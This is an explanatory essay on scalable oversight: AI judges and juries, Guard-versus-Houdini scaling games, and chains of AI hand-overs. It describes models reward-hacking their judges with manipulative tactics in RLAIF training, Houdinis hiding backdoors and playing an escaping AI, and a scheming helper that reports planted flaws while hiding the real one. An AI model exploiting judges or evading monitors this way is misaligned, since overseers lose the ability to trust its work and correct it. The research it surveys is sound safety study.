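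Different models may still make many of the same mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, asked small models from several companies to mark answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The best judges were right about 89% of the time. If three such judges had made independent mistakes, a majority vote would have been right almost 97% of the time, but voting added only 0.06 percentage points. Letting the judges debate lowered their accuracy in every arrangement tested. Marking with the correct answers in view is a different task from judging a safety claim, but the results show that a second or third model can add very little.

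### Diverse juries against judge hacking

Juries might also help against judge hacking, in which an AI system learns to win approval by exploiting a judge's errors. Some models trained on human feedback have done this. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that consistent human errors could let dishonest debaters win. They proposed juries of varied judges as a possible defence, since a trick that works on one kind of judge might fail on the others.

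Suppose each of three judges is fooled by 20% of false arguments. If the same arguments fool all three, a majority vote is no better than a single judge. If no argument fools more than one judge, the majority is never fooled. If the judges' errors are independent, about 10% of false arguments fool at least two of them.

That 10% is reassuring only if the system picks its arguments without regard to the judges. A system that has trained against the same jury many times could learn which arguments fall in the overlap and always use them. The jury would make a winning trick harder to learn but wouldn't guarantee that it fails. Carro and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their debaters had to defend assigned statements and weren't trained to beat a particular jury. To test the proposal, researchers would have to train debaters against uniform and diverse juries, then compare how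 often each jury accepted false claims.

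## Does the help keep working as the judged system grows more capable?

Critics, debates and juries can all make a judge more accurate, but developers keep making the judged systems more capable. Help that is good enough this year may fail as the capability gap between the system and its judge widens. Researchers have begun to measure this effect by having weaker AI models judge stronger ones, but they have not yet run comparable experiments with human judges.

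### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They made many language models play both roles against each other and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. Each model got a separate rating for each role, since a model can be good at hiding things and bad at finding them. For general ability, they used the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

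They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't play at all. Above it, skill rises steadily with ability until the model plays perfectly, and then more ability makes no difference. A simple counting game roughly confirmed this pattern, and they went on to four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one hidden killer (the Houdini) who removes a player each night.
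- In Debate, the Guard judges between two more capable debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard inspects it.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's. On Chatbot Arena, a lead of that size means people prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

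| Game | More capable Guards | More capable Houdinis | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Do better | Do about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Do much better | Do better | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Do slightly better | Do much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Do better | Do about the same | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate is barely better than tossing a coin. Its success rate is far higher than those of the other games, but a judge who chose a side at random would be right in half of the debates, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The success rates fall further as the gap widens, and the rate for debate settles at about 50%.

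Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis to deceive, so they didn't test a system that had learned to deceive for its own reasons. The tasks were also simple. Many of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than escaping. More capable Houdinis won at Backdoor Code mostly because their flaws worked, and they were no better at getting a working flaw past the Guard. We can therefore infer little about a real AGI from the exact percentages. The differences between the games are more useful, because they suggest that some kinds of oversight will fail much sooner than others.

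### One large gap or several small ones

The percentages in the table already include one way of helping the Guard, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted Guard checks a slightly stronger system. If that system passes, it becomes the Guard for a stronger one. This continues up to the system that people care about, and every step has to succeed.

Whether this helps depends on how the Guard does against a Houdini of equal general ability. Let A be the Guard's advantage in such a match, in Elo points, and let D be the whole gap. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the gap is divided into n equal steps, then the chance of success is

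(1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400)))ⁿ

For a gap of 500 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | No advantage | 200-point advantage | 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 36% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 49% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 11% | 44% |

Smaller steps make each check easier but add checks that can fail. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, dividing the gap lowers the chance of success. With a 400-point advantage, two or three steps raise the chance of success from about a third to a half. Developers who plan to oversee each new system with the previous one therefore need a check that favours the checker and continues to do so as both sides improve. In Backdoor Code the advantage doesn't last, because Houdinis gain more from extra ability than Guards do.

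### Training against a judge

A system in training gets many more chances to find its judge's weaknesses than these Houdinis had. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model to win an AI judge's approval. The researchers trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge, which stayed fixed throughout. They knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

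Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. One manipulative tactic appeared in about 90% of the model's answers when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the model to play a critic as well, which won when the judge rejected the answer. With this form of debate, the judge stayed about as accurate as it had been at the start. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, but that is only two percentage points. It probably matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers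 can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers.

These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some such way. However, an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate made the model more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge.

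When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words, the model exploited it faster. Letting the model answer the critic made up for most of this, and accuracy came close to what the normal judge achieved with a single critique. But the weaker judge's critic often won by bluffing, so better results didn't mean the arguments had become more honest.

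They also tested whether a critic that can recognize correct solutions can convince the judge. They used the correct answers to train a critic to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do this well. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a capable enough helper will make up for a weak judge.

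### The judge's own ability or the gap?

If the judge and the system improve by the same amount, oversight stays equally effective when its success depends on the capability gap between them, but improves when the judge's own ability matters more.

Wang tried to separate the two in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026). Wang trained two small language models on school arithmetic problems, using judges of various sizes from several developers, for twelve combinations in all. No combination raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, but the judges' approval rose wherever Wang recorded it. The best judge accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers at the start and about half late in training. The other judges ended up accepting 76% to 99%.

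In one comparison, a judge with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) graded a model with half a billion, while a judge with 7 billion graded a model with 1.5 billion. The first judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner, even though it was larger relative to its model. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to end up less badly fooled (a correlation of −0.69).

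This suggests that the judge's own ability matters, but twelve combinations are too few to separate its effect statistically from that of the gap. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they marked. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as its model did, so the study provides very little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the system. Claude Opus 5.5 did the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, so the paper is a small example of AI-produced safety research that one person had to check.

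Elasky and colleagues also studied the gap, using a critic to help weaker models judge stronger ones. The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone and how much the critic raised the judge's score, on a 100-point scale that gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
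| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | None |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |

The critic helped as much when the capability gap between the judge and the judged system was widest as when it was narrowest. Elasky and colleagues suggest that before relying on a critic, developers should test whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its claims. However, their critic was the same model that had produced the answer, so it was as capable as the judged system, and they didn't train it to win. Kenton's experiments show that training a critic to win can change the results.

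All of these judges were language models, and we can't use their rates to predict the rates for people, who might do better or worse. A frozen model makes the same mistake every time, whereas a person may notice that the answers have become strange, talk to a colleague and raise their standards. But people get tired and can't mark as many answers as training requires, so models will probably do most of this judging. In the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, people also accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, so judge hacking can happen with human judges too.

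### Ten hand-overs in a row

If judges struggle to assess systems far more capable than they are, developers might try to keep the gap small. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people begin with an AI system, Agent 0, that they have good reason to believe isn't scheming. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to assess Agent 1. If the assessment is good enough, Agent 1 joins the team that assesses Agent 2, and people hand over more of the work each time. The hope is that if every step is small, each agent can manage the research needed for the next. Anthropic's August risk report included a review by Claude, which is an early version of this approach.

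The plan works only if the whole chain holds. Suppose there are ten hand-overs, each judged correctly with probability 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten judgements are correct is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A judge who is right 19 times out of 20 has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake over ten hand-overs. To have a 99% chance of getting all ten right, the judge would need to be right 99.9% of the time. Engels and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. To keep the total risk of a mistake over ten hand-overs that low, the judge could be wrong only about once in 100,000 judgements.

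Some of these mistakes would be false rejections, which mostly cause delays. But once the judges accept an unsafe system, that system helps judge its successor, so we should not expect the later judgements to be 95% reliable.

The error rate will probably change from one hand-over to the next. Judges might improve because they have better helpers, or get worse because the systems become harder to understand.

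| Chance of a mistake at each hand-over | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% |
| 0.1% every time | 99% |
| 5% at first, then half as much each time | 90% |
| 0.1% at first, then twice as much each time | 28% |

A judge who starts very reliable but gets worse can end up with a much weaker chain than one who starts mediocre and improves. A good record over the first few hand-overs is therefore limited evidence about the last few. In the bottom row, the chance of a mistake is below 1% at the fourth hand-over but passes 50% at the tenth.

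### Who checks the helper?

People can directly examine Agent 0, the weakest agent in the chain. When Agent 5 helps them assess Agent 6, they trust Agent 5 because of an assessment that Agent 4 helped write. They can still run their own tests, but they learn less from those tests as the agents become harder to understand.

The problem is worse if the helper is closely related to the system it judges. A developer may build the new system from the helper's own parameters or train both on much of the same data. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents trained to satisfy the same flawed reward will share that reward's biases. An honest helper may miss a flaw in the new system because it has the same flaw. A scheming helper might approve its successor because it recognises that they share a hidden aim.

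Suppose there is a 5% chance that the helper has a hidden aim, and that if it does, the new system inherits that aim. A helper with the aim will always approve the new system, so the helper's approval can't bring the risk from this shared aim below 5%, however many tests it runs. Only evidence that doesn't come from the helper can reduce that risk.

People could test the helper on systems with planted flaws and count how many it catches. This would reveal a careless or incapable helper, but a scheming one could report every planted flaw and then deliberately leave out the real one. People could also read the helper's work, but people in the study by Shenoy and colleagues could barely recognise sabotaged safety research, even with AI help. A better safeguard is a second helper, made by another developer with different training data, that reports directly to the human judges.

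Wang ran a small test of that idea. Wrong answers optimized to fool the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but those optimized to fool two larger Qwen judges sometimes did. Wang also cites work by Zhou in which such errors carried over between model families. A judge from another developer is therefore worth having, but it may not be fully independent.

### Reasons to expect the chain to hold

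Some researchers think early helpers needn't be perfect because they can correct one another. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), Joshua Clymer suggests that developers could create a varied population of AI researchers, each likely to go wrong in a slightly different way. These AIs would examine one another's behaviour and internal activity and repair the faults they found. Clymer isn't sure this would work, but he thinks catching an AI that pretends to be aligned is a more tractable problem than jumping straight to a far more capable system.

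Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that take over almost all safety work. If the first of these systems are aligned, competent and wise enough, they will work on making their successors more so. Small faults would then shrink from one generation to the next, as in the third row of the table above. People could keep tasks the early systems do badly, such as deciding when to build something more capable, and hand them over later. The essay recommends starting with systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, since they are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

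The essay gives such systems perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks if they get a good start, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers. It acknowledges that nobody knows how this self-correction would work, how good the start has to be, or whether the effect is real. Keeping alignment up with capability might take very little extra effort, or ten times as much work as improving capability. In the second case, a developer racing a competitor would be tempted to move on before the helpers had finished.

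The 90% figure also assumes that people have already dealt with scheming and with systems that behave differently when they notice a test. Redwood Research sets both problems aside to concentrate on the rest, but these two problems make the first judgement so hard. If people had a 70% chance of starting with a system that was good enough, and the chain then held 90% of the time, the plan would succeed about 63% of the time.
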